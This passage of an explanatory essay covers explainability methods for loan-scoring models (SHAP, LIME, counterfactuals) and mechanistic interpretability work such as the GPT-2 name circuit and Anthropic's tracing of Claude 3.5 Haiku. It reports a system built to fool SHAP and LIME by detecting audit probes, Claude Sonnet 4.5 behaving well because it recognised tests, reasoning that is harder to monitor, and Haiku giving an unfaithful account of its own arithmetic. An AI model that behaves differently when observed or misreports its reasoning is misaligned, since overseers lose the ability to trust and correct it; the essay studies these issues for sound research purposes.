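Part of the gap comes from the two inputs acting together. Income alone adds 0.05 and missed payments alone add 0.20, for a total of 0.25. The remaining 0.05 appears only when both are present, perhaps because missed payments are a worse sign in someone with little money to spare. The formula splits that 0.05 equally between the inputs, so the final scores alone don't reveal it. The CFPB's *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*, an archived post, acknowledged that lenders might wonder how to comply when a decision depends on complex interrelationships. It pointed to the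 flexibility in the rules, including that lenders don't have to describe how or why a factor mattered.

Shapley justified his solution by proving that it is the only one with four properties. The shares add up to the total, which researchers call completeness. Inputs that contribute equally get equal shares, and an input that never changes the output gets zero. The last property is linearity, which means that if a lender averages the outputs of two models, each input's attribution for the combined model is the average of its attributions for the two models.

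On a scorecard, where points add up, the Shapley value of a factor is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average for all applicants. That is the second method in the commentary, so SHAP can be seen as extending an accepted practice to models that don't add up points. This extension takes a lot of computation, because 40 inputs have more than a trillion subsets. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample or, for decision trees, uses shortcuts based on the trees' structure.

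### Local approximations and counterfactuals

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model near a single case with a simpler one. It makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs them all through the model, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and they depend on how LIME alters the copies and what it treats as close.

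In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues applied LIME to a model that predicts whether German loans will go bad. The model estimated one applicant's risk at 82 per cent, and LIME identified a low current-account balance and a young age as the main reasons. An auditor could read that explanation in seconds but could not judge from it how good the model was. Of the 59 loans in the test set that the model rated bad, 38 were actually good. Its accuracy was 74 per cent, lower than the 82.5 per cent it would have scored by rating every loan good. Damen and colleagues therefore advise judging an explanation together with the model's performance.

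A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, such as "with two fewer missed payments, you would have been approved." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the idea for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their method searches for the application x′ that is closest to the real one, x, among those that would have received a different decision. If the bank approves anyone with a predicted risk of 0.40 or less, the search minimises the distance between x and x′ while keeping the predicted risk for x′ at or below 0.40.

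This kind of explanation is easy to verify, since the bank can run the altered application and see whether the model approves it. It is also close to what the EU's Court of Justice suggested in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case. But an applicant usually has many counterfactuals. Two fewer missed payments might get her the loan, and so might another €9,000 of income. Which is "closest" depends on how many euros the software treats as equal to one missed payment, and the bank chooses that number. She can't undo a missed payment, though she can dispute one that the bank recorded by mistake. Even if she earns the extra €9,000 by next year, the bank may refuse her, because it may be using a different model by then.

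Attributions are a poor substitute for this information. In the two-input example, the risk with only income known was 0.35, below the bank's limit. That figure is an average over many people's payment records, some of which would still have led to a refusal, so an applicant can't conclude from it that a better payment record would have got her the loan.

### The same behaviour gets the same explanation

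Every number in the two-input example came from running the model on chosen inputs, so none of them depended on how the model produced its outputs. Suppose one network combines income and missed payments early on into a single measure of financial strain and calculates the risk from that. A second network processes the two inputs separately and combines them only in its last layer. If both return the same risk for every possible application, v(S) is the same for every subset, and so are the Shapley values. LIME and a search for counterfactuals would also give the same results for both networks, apart from the randomness in LIME's sampling.

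Using the model's internals does not necessarily change this. Integrated Gradients, a popular attribution method for neural networks, uses the slope of the output with respect to each input, which software normally needs the weights to calculate. But two networks that compute the same function have the same slopes, so they get the same attributions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced the method in 2017, made this a design requirement. A few other methods, which pass scores backwards through the layers, can give such networks different attributions.

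For many purposes it doesn't matter which network the bank has. An attribution shows that, compared with a stated baseline, certain inputs moved this model's output by certain amounts. In the example, missed payments raised the applicant's predicted risk three times as much as income did. This is enough for an applicant who wants to know which part of her file to check. It is also useful to a loan officer who knows that the bank has since corrected one of the missed payments, because it shows that the score depended heavily on them. A bank can produce such an explanation without access to the model's weights.

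An attribution is less useful to a developer who wants to know whether a language model refuses requests because they are dangerous or because they resemble safety tests. The word "explosive" could get a high score in either case.

Even people with simpler needs may struggle with the usual tools. One specialist whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed called SHAP too technical for most end-users. Others said few companies had staff who could apply advanced methods properly. A bank can turn the scores into a short list of reasons for its customers, but someone at the bank still has to choose the baseline and the method.

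### When methods disagree

The choice of explanation method can change which factors appear influential. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets, which covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. They measured how often two methods picked the same inputs as most important for a case, ranked them in the same order, and agreed on whether each pushed the output up or down. The methods often disagreed. The researchers also surveyed 25 data scientists and found that they had no principled way to settle such conflicts, and that some went with a favourite method.

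The two-input example shows how such conflicts arise. A lender could skip the averaging and measure how far the risk falls when each input is removed from the full application. Income would then score 0.10 and missed payments 0.25, which add up to 0.35, more than the gap they are supposed to explain. If the lender instead measured the effect of each input by itself, the scores would be 0.05 and 0.20, which add up to 0.25, less than the gap. The ranking is the same each time, but with 40 inputs that interact it often won't be.

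Shapley values for the same decision can also differ, depending on how the software fills in inputs treated as unknown. Suppose a model receives an applicant's debts and postcode but uses only the debts. The average predicted risk is 0.30, applicants with heavy debts get 0.50, and everyone in this applicant's postcode has heavy debts. One version of SHAP fills in unknown inputs with values from any other applicant, and assigns 0.20 to debts and 0 to the postcode. Another version uses values only from applicants who match her on the known inputs. Knowing her postcode then raises the average output to 0.50, as knowing her debts does, so each input gets 0.10.

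An American lender using the second version might list the postcode as a reason for refusal, although the commentary allows only factors "actually scored". The first version avoids that mistake, but it creates applications that could not exist, such as one from someone in that postcode with no debts. The model's output for such an application may be meaningless.

### Models built to look innocent

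A dishonest company can also exploit these unrealistic applications to hide a biased system. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), using records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. For each dataset, they built a biased classifier that decided by race alone or, for the loans, by gender alone, and a harmless classifier that used unrelated inputs. They also trained a detector to tell real records from the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP create. The combined system sent real records to the biased classifier and artificial ones to the harmless classifier.

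Real people therefore got biased decisions, while the explanation methods mostly received outputs from the harmless classifier. In many cases, the unrelated inputs replaced race or gender as the most influential factors. LIME was easier to manipulate than SHAP. A company could have shown an auditor those attributions, calculated correctly with standard software, as evidence that its system ignored gender.

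Defenders of the methods blamed the sampling. *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) made the artificial records more realistic by generating them with software that had learned the patterns in the training data. The detector then distinguished them from real records less reliably, and LIME and SHAP became harder to fool. This protects an auditor who controls how the records are generated, but not one who receives finished attributions from the company. An auditor with access to the model could also take real loan applications, change only the gender, and compare the decisions. Most of the altered applications would still look real, so the biased classifier would probably process them and its decisions would reveal the bias.

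### What attributions cannot guarantee

These explanations can mislead even when a company uses them honestly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, where "feature" means an input, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They proved that, for fairly flexible kinds of model such as neural networks, all such methods can fail to do better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves. The result covers inferences about how the output responds to small changes in an input, whether the model relies on an irrelevant input, and what a person could do to get a different decision.

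A model with one input is enough to see the difficulty. With a single input, completeness forces the attribution to equal the model's output minus its average output. Suppose a lender's applicants ask for one of four amounts, all equally common, and two models predict these risks:

| Amount requested | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| €9,000 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
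| €10,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| €11,000 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models predict an average risk of 0.5. For an applicant who wants €10,000, both predict a risk of 0.6, so the amount has an attribution of +0.1 in each. She might reasonably decide to ask for €1,000 less, which would lower her risk to 0.4 under model A but raise it to 0.8 under model B. The attribution is correct for both models, so she can't tell from it which one she faces.

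The theorem shows only that attributions can fail in this way. Model B is a strange way to judge loans, and a lender can rule it out by building a model whose predicted risk never falls as the loan amount rises. The applicant could then act on a positive attribution much more safely, though she still would not know how much less to request. Some of the specialists interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues warned that making a model easier to interpret can reduce its accuracy, and this restriction may do so if the true relationship between loan amount and risk is more complicated.

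Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva tried to repair the scores themselves in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025). For some classifiers, even exact SHAP scores mislead people about which inputs matter more. The researchers kept Shapley's way of averaging but redefined v, the quantity that it averages. The new scores avoided all the known misleading cases, and the researchers proposed changes to existing software that barely slow it down. However, the new scores still describe only the relation between a model's inputs and outputs, so two networks that behave identically would receive the same scores.

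Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the applicant who wants €10,000, that means running her application again at €9,000. A lender could use attributions to pick a few factors to test, then check any advice in the refusal letter against the model before sending it.

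## Mechanistic interpretability and what a mechanism claim asserts

Two networks that predict the same risk for every loan applicant get the same attributions, even if only one of them computes a measure of financial strain as an intermediate step. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out which of the two networks a bank is using. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as explaining how neural networks work by uncovering "their underlying causal mechanisms". Because the mechanisms are supposed to be causal, researchers can test claims about them. Researchers who claim that a network computes financial strain should be able to change that measure inside the network and predict the effect on its risk estimate.

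To get that far, researchers have to identify what a network represents and then trace how it uses those representations to reach an output.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that stands for something, such as French text or the front of a car. Early studies of image models found many units that stood for more than one thing, which makes it hard to read a network unit by unit. The most famous responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire.

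The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of activations and letting the combinations overlap. Suppose three features share two activations, which can be negative in this part of the network. Feature A is the pattern (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). To detect a feature, a later unit multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in that feature's pattern, adds the results, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

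When only A is present, the readings are 1 for A and 0 for the other two. When A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are about 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features are still detected. When all three are present, the activations cancel out and all three readings are 0. The scheme therefore works only if few features are active at once. It also makes single activations hard to interpret, since the first activation responds to all three features.

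A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to untangle the first. It takes a list of activations, x, and rewrites it as a sum of a few patterns from a long list of candidates:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern that may correspond to a feature, each f is the strength of that pattern in x (zero or more), and b is a constant. The number of patterns, n, is usually much larger than the number of activations. In a common design, training minimises

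‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term penalises a poor copy of x, the second penalises heavy use of the patterns, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then collect the texts that make, say, f₇ large and give the pattern a label such as "legal language".

The label is a hypothesis. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that a pattern may fail to appear in some texts that contain the concept it seems to represent. The copy x̂ is also imperfect, and what it leaves out may affect the model's behaviour.

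### Circuits and attribution graphs

A circuit is a small set of a network's components, and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. The components can be attention heads, units or features.

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another as a model responds to a single prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* credits the method to two 2025 papers, one led by Ameisen and the other by Lindsey. Unlike the attributions that lenders use, the graph includes steps between the input and the output. Given "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a graph might show a feature for Dallas strengthening one for Texas, which then raises the score of "Austin". Goodfire tried the method on a mechanism researchers already knew. This is a useful check because most models have no known correct answer to compare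 the graph with.

### How GPT-2 small completes a sentence

One of the most closely studied circuits is in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model turns into probabilities. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 per cent accuracy in its own run of the task, so the success rate probably depends on the prompts and the scoring.

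Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in seven groups. Three of the groups do most of the work:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads draw on the first "John" and record that the name has appeared before, and where.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) draw on the second "John" and pass that record to the name mover heads.
3. Also at "to", the name mover heads steer clear of "John", draw mainly on "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

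The heads that detect repetition influence the model's choice mostly through information about position. The researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that gave a different position for the first mention. The gap between the two names' scores shrank almost as much as when they changed the S-inhibition heads directly. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had little effect. So the model mainly avoids the place where the repeated name first appeared, whatever the name is. Someone who knew only that the model picks the unrepeated name would not have guessed this.

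Two of the other groups work together to detect the repeated name in a second way. Another group, the negative name mover heads, lowers the score of the right answer, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. The seventh group consists of backup heads, which the researchers found only when they switched off the name movers.

### Activation patching

Wang and colleagues found these heads by interfering with the network. The basic technique is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. With invented numbers for the Mary and John sentence, they might look like this:

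| Run | Second mention | Change inside the model | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | John | None | 3.5 |
| Corrupted | Mary | None | −3.5 |
| Patched | Mary | One head's output copied from the clean run | −2.1 |

Writing LD for the difference in the last column, the effect of the patch is

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted) = (−2.1 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.2.

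A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the original answer. This head restores a fifth of the difference. Researchers repeat the procedure for every head and look for those with large effects.

Patching can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions answer different questions. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the part is necessary to maintain it. Suppose heads A and B both feed a third head, C:

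| What C needs | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect | The behaviour breaks |
| Either A or B | The behaviour returns | No effect |

A researcher who tried only one direction could miss A completely.

The result also depends on how the two prompts differ. In the example above, both sentences contain a repeated name, so patching between them can't reveal a head that detects only that some name is repeated. Changing the second "John" to "Alice" would reveal it, because then no name appears twice. Patching would still miss heads that respond to something both prompts share, such as English grammar.

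Patching one head at a time can miss important components even with a sensible pair of prompts. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the second name and measured the logit difference, this method detected only one of the three name movers. Wang and colleagues used path patching, a more precise method that changes only what one component passes directly to another. They first found the heads that directly affected the output, then the heads that affected those, and so on back towards the input.

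### Sufficiency, necessity and minimality

Establishing a circuit takes more than finding heads with large effects. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by knocking out heads, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The average preserves information about grammar but not about which name is repeated.

Wang and colleagues tested sufficiency by knocking out every head outside the circuit and running what remained. The gap between the names was 0.46 smaller than the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the performance. They call this test "faithfulness", a narrower use of the word than usual because it compares only performance. The test is also fairly easy to pass, since a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model.

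Necessity was harder to show. When the researchers knocked out all three name movers, the gap fell by only 5 per cent because the backup heads did the copying instead. The team suspected that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. So if a test of a mechanism claim removes a part and finds little change, that does not prove the model wasn't using the part.

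Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the circuit was complete. If M is the whole model, C the circuit, K any set of heads in the circuit, and F the average gap between the names, then

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every choice of K. If K is the name movers, the full model still performs well without them. A circuit that omits the backup heads does badly, and the large difference shows that something is missing. The 26-head circuit did well when the researchers chose K at random or removed whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging choices, they found differences as large as 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's original gap. The model must have ways of solving the task that their account leaves out.

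Minimality asks whether the circuit contains anything it doesn't need. For each component v, the researchers looked for a set K such that removing v as well as K made a clear difference:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

K is needed because removing one name mover may change little while the others still work, so the researchers first removed the rest of its group. Removing each component changed the gap by at least 1 per cent of its original size, so none was irrelevant, though some contributed very little. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, many studies skip this test and claim only that a circuit is sufficient.

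Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model avoids repeated names, repeating the right answer should make it err more often. They inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model then scored "John" above "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent before. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit, and that they did not fully understand what happened inside the model when it processed the new sentences.

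### What the claim adds to an attribution

An attribution for the original sentence would probably give the second "John" a high score, since changing it to "Mary" reverses the answer. Wang and colleagues make the more specific claim that disrupting what the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers will make the name movers draw more on the first "John" and shrink the gap in favour of "Mary". A model without such heads could give identical answers and get the same attribution, but their claim would be false of that model.

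A mechanism claim asserts what would happen if an internal part were different while the input stayed the same. To be testable, it has to identify the part, the behaviour, the change, the expected result and the range of inputs for which this holds. The range matters because patching experiments provide evidence only about prompts like the ones used, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. The extra sentence about Mary's good day took GPT-2 small outside the range Wang and colleagues had analysed.

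The developer whose model refuses every dangerous request in testing could examine the claim that refusals depend on a single pattern in the model's activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) gives this as an example of a claim with a testable prediction, namely that removing the pattern should make the model comply. If the prediction were confirmed, the developer would learn how the model refuses, but not whether danger or test-like phrasing triggers the refusal. To learn that, the developer would need to find a feature for test-like phrasing, suppress it without changing the request, and see whether the model still refuses.

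### How much of a large model anyone can explain

The GPT-2 circuit partly explains how a small model handles one sentence pattern. Wang and colleagues left out the layers of ordinary units between the attention heads, although the model could not do the task when they knocked out all of those layers except the first. They also took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family. Some of the heads that directly affected its output did not draw on either name, which suggests that the larger model uses a more complicated method.

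Larger models take far more work. A DeepMind study in 2023 spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the parts it identified performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. By December 2025, Nanda and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered near-complete reverse-engineering of today's models "far out of reach". They listed several obstacles:

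- Superposition makes features hard to separate, especially when a feature is spread over several layers.
- Sparse autoencoders still copy activations imperfectly, with no sign that the error will disappear.
- Models repair themselves, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads, so removing a part gives misleading results.
- Modern systems write long chains of reasoning and use software tools, so the computation behind an action extends over many steps.

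The last obstacle is probably the most serious for a developer. The GPT-2 circuit explains the choice of a single word, whereas a model working as an agent may produce thousands of words before it does anything of interest. Even with small networks, researchers can disagree about what they have found. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of one mechanism, both of which turned out to be partly right.

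### The dispute over full reverse-engineering

In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that full reverse-engineering would probably never work. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They argue that the important patterns in such systems appear at a higher level, and that studying the smallest parts can mislead.

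They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out exceptions, and that dangerous behaviour often occurs in exceptional cases. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, the model would hardly need to be so large.

This argument is strong against explaining a whole model but weaker against explaining a single behaviour. Three steps describe most of what GPT-2 small does with Mary and John, even though they omit nearly everything else the model can do. The sentence with a second "Mary" supports both sides, because it was an exceptional case that the original analysis did not cover, but the researchers thought of it because of that analysis.

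Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record, which they consider poor after more than a decade of work. Their examples include units in a language model that seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of texts, and sparse autoencoders that did worse than a simple method at detecting harmful requests. Saliency maps, another of their examples, are weaker evidence against reverse-engineering because they are a form of attribution. They highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output and don't describe a mechanism.

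Hendrycks and Hiscott favour putting more effort into representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many units that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. This approach also works with a model's internals, and it can support a mechanism claim if changing a pattern changes the behaviour as predicted. It does not require a step-by-step account of how the model produces the pattern.

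Cammarata's essay challenges the assumption that networks are hopelessly tangled. He helped find the original example of superposition in an image model and now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. After changes to that model's design, with its size and training data unchanged, he could interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the units in its last layer, where he had once found almost none interpretable. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of units in Qwen3-32B, a language model with about 32 billion weights, have one main function when each unit's positive and negative activations are counted separately.

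Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If he is right, researchers could study units directly and would have less need for sparse autoencoders. The compression argument would still apply, because a complete list of what each unit responds to would be far too long for anyone to hold in mind and would not explain how the units combine to produce a refusal.

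### Two leading teams change their priorities

Nanda and colleagues took a middle position in December 2025, when they announced that their Google DeepMind team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what they call pragmatic interpretability. Under this approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a measurable version of it in current models, and try the simplest methods first. Nanda and colleagues say this is broader than mechanistic interpretability and that they don't much mind what people call it.

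Their experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them, largely trying to reduce the copying error, but found it hard to say how much a lower error helped. They learned more from practical tests, where they had expected detectors built from sparse autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary detectors. For the most part, they did not. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simpler tools work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

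The other reason was that a method with very little theory behind it had worked. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers reduced that recognition by subtracting a pattern of activity obtained by comparing just two prompts, even though they had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model.

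Anthropic's own team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. It now gives priority to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers rely heavily on reading what models write, including their reasoning, and newer models can do more without writing it down. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in the real world, including by attacking computer systems, and people want to know why.

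Neither team has given up looking inside models, and many other researchers still pursue the original goal. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 30 to 60 people worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. Anthropic continues to use sparse autoencoders, and the June edition of its *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool.

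Critics of the pragmatic turn worry that it will crowd out research with no clear practical use yet. One commenter on the DeepMind post argues that people can rarely foresee the uses of the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its expected benefits within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, complains that work on a model's internals now has to beat methods that need fewer resources on some measured task, so work that produces only understanding tends to disappear.

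The same post criticises one of the newer tools, the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes a set of activations in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward true descriptions. The descriptions became more informative during training, but the forum post warns that they can contain fabrications. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods.

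Suppose such a tool indicated that activity representing the idea of being tested was present each time the developer's model refused a request. That would be a good lead, but the activity might accompany the refusals without causing them. The developer would have a mechanism claim only after predicting that the refusals would stop without this activity. The developer could test that claim by suppressing the activity and sending the same requests again.

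## Cases where the two kinds of explanation come apart

A bank that scores loan applications with a printed scorecard can use that card to explain a refusal to an applicant and the scoring method to a researcher. If the bank replaces the card with a neural network, an accurate explanation of how the network works may be useless to the applicant, while one she can understand may be false.

### When the factors are the mechanism

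On the scorecard in the earlier example, the applicant got 55 points, 10 of them for missed payments. Suppose the pass mark is 110. The bank can explain the refusal by sending her a copy of the card, because the decision depended on nothing else.

The same copy would satisfy the researcher. Here, "Missed payments lower the score" is a claim about the mechanism that anyone can test by changing the card. If the entry for her payment record goes from 10 to 25, her total should go from 55 to 70. Every applicant with the same record should also gain 15 points, whatever their income, because the card only adds up points. ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft of TS 6254 would call the card intrinsically interpretable.

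This works only if the card is short and its entries are clear. One entry might be a credit score that the bank buys from another company. If a network produced that score, the card explains how the total was calculated but not how the credit score was.

### A true description the applicant can't use

Suppose the bank now uses a network, and a research team has worked out how it assesses applicants. Eleven units in the third layer combine income and missed payments into a measure of financial strain, and six units in the fifth layer compare that measure with the size of the loan. Patching experiments support each step. The bank sends the team's report to the applicant.

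Everything in the report is correct, but the applicant can't learn from it whether the bank had her payment record right, or what to change before she applies again. Part of the problem is the technical language, and part is that the report gives a global explanation when she needs a local one. In the ISO/IEC draft, a global explanation describes how a model determines its predictions in general, and a local one describes how it determined a single prediction. The bank could add the activations from her own application, but a strain reading of 0.83 would mean nothing to her.

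The research could still improve her letter. Suppose the team found that missed payments add more strain when income is low. The bank could then write, "Your two missed payments counted for more than usual because your income is low." Shapley values would not have shown this interaction, because they divide joint effects between the inputs. Someone would still have to write the sentence and check it against the circuit.

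### What an accurate list of factors leaves open

A refusal letter might correctly list three factors: a short time at the current address, a new bank account and a prepaid phone. All three are common among people who have just moved to the country. The same list could come from a network that counts each factor separately, or from one that uses them to estimate internally whether the applicant is a newcomer and lowers her score on that basis.

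A researcher could look for that internal estimate, suppress it and see whether newcomers' scores rise. An auditor worried about unfair results can do something easier and compare refusal rates for newcomers and for other people who repay equally well. The mechanism matters more when the bank tries to fix the problem, because deleting the question about phones may achieve little if the network can make much the same estimate from the other two answers.

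A list of factors can also be a poor guide to what a model will do with unfamiliar inputs. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The model answered basketball when researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to guess when they asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. An attribution would probably give the name a high score in both cases, and that score would be correct.

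The researchers found that features for being unable to answer are active by default, and that features for familiar people and things suppress them. This suggests a weakness that a list of influential words would not reveal. If the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, recognition alone may switch off the default and lead the model to make something up. Anthropic reports that this does happen. The researchers also caused it deliberately by activating the "known answer" features, after which the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

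Some of their other experiments did not work as expected. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal strength to get clear effects, which suggested to them that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The same research includes a case in which the model gave a false account of its own method. The researchers asked Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. It might have memorised the answer, or learned the longhand method that children learn at school. They traced the computation with an attribution graph and found that it had done neither. Two paths ran in parallel:

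1. One path dealt with rough size. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other path dealt with last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 worked like an entry in a memorised table, and led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The model then combined the two results. Of all the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

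The researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to find out what each feature responded to. They also found the 6-and-9 feature active in text with no plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where the model had to predict the minute an observation would end. That observation had started at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes.

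The 6-and-9 feature was active again when the model had to predict the year of publication in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. A journal whose first volume came out in 1960 reaches volume 36 in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The last digit of 8 matches the mechanism claim, since 9 plus 9 is 18.

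The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens to get 9. This is partly right, because the model did use the 6 and the 9 to get the 5. But it got the 9 in the tens place by combining the 5 with the rough estimate, not by carrying a 1.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training. If so, its explanation differs from its method because it learned explaining and calculating as two separate skills, not because it was hiding anything.

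The false account can mislead people even though the answer was right. Someone who believed it would expect the model to add two 20-digit numbers just as reliably, because longhand addition repeats the same small step however long the numbers are. That expectation is unjustified for a method that depends on a rough estimate of the total.

Anthropic says that even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The method could therefore have missed a small contribution from something like carrying. It also took people a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words.

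### Generated rationales in TS 6254

The contents list of the TS 6254 draft includes "Rationale generation as auxiliary output" among the methods of explainability. With this method, a system produces reasons along with its decision. Haiku's account of how it did its sum is similar, except that the researchers had to ask for it.

In the draft's terms, that account is a justification but not a true rationale, because the longhand steps lead to 95 but are not what the model did. The draft still counts any justification as an explanation if it is expressed understandably. The account also does well on behavioural accuracy, since anyone who follows the steps gets 95. It does equally well on simulatability, which the draft defines as people's ability to apply the stated criteria in their heads and obtain the output.

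Yet the draft also lists "ensuring that a decision was taken for the right reasons" among the purposes of explainability, and Haiku's account does not help with that purpose. An annex on limitations includes headings on over-interpretation and excessive persuasion, so the drafters were aware of related dangers. A bank that buys a system with generated explanations would benefit from specifying in the contract that it wants rationales and asking how the supplier checks them.

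### How far written reasoning reflects computation

Haiku explained its sum after giving the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, in a chain of thought (CoT). The model draws on the earlier words as it produces the later ones, so the text can be part of the computation, which ought to make it more trustworthy than an explanation given afterwards. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) warns that the written steps are not always faithful to the reasoning the model actually used.

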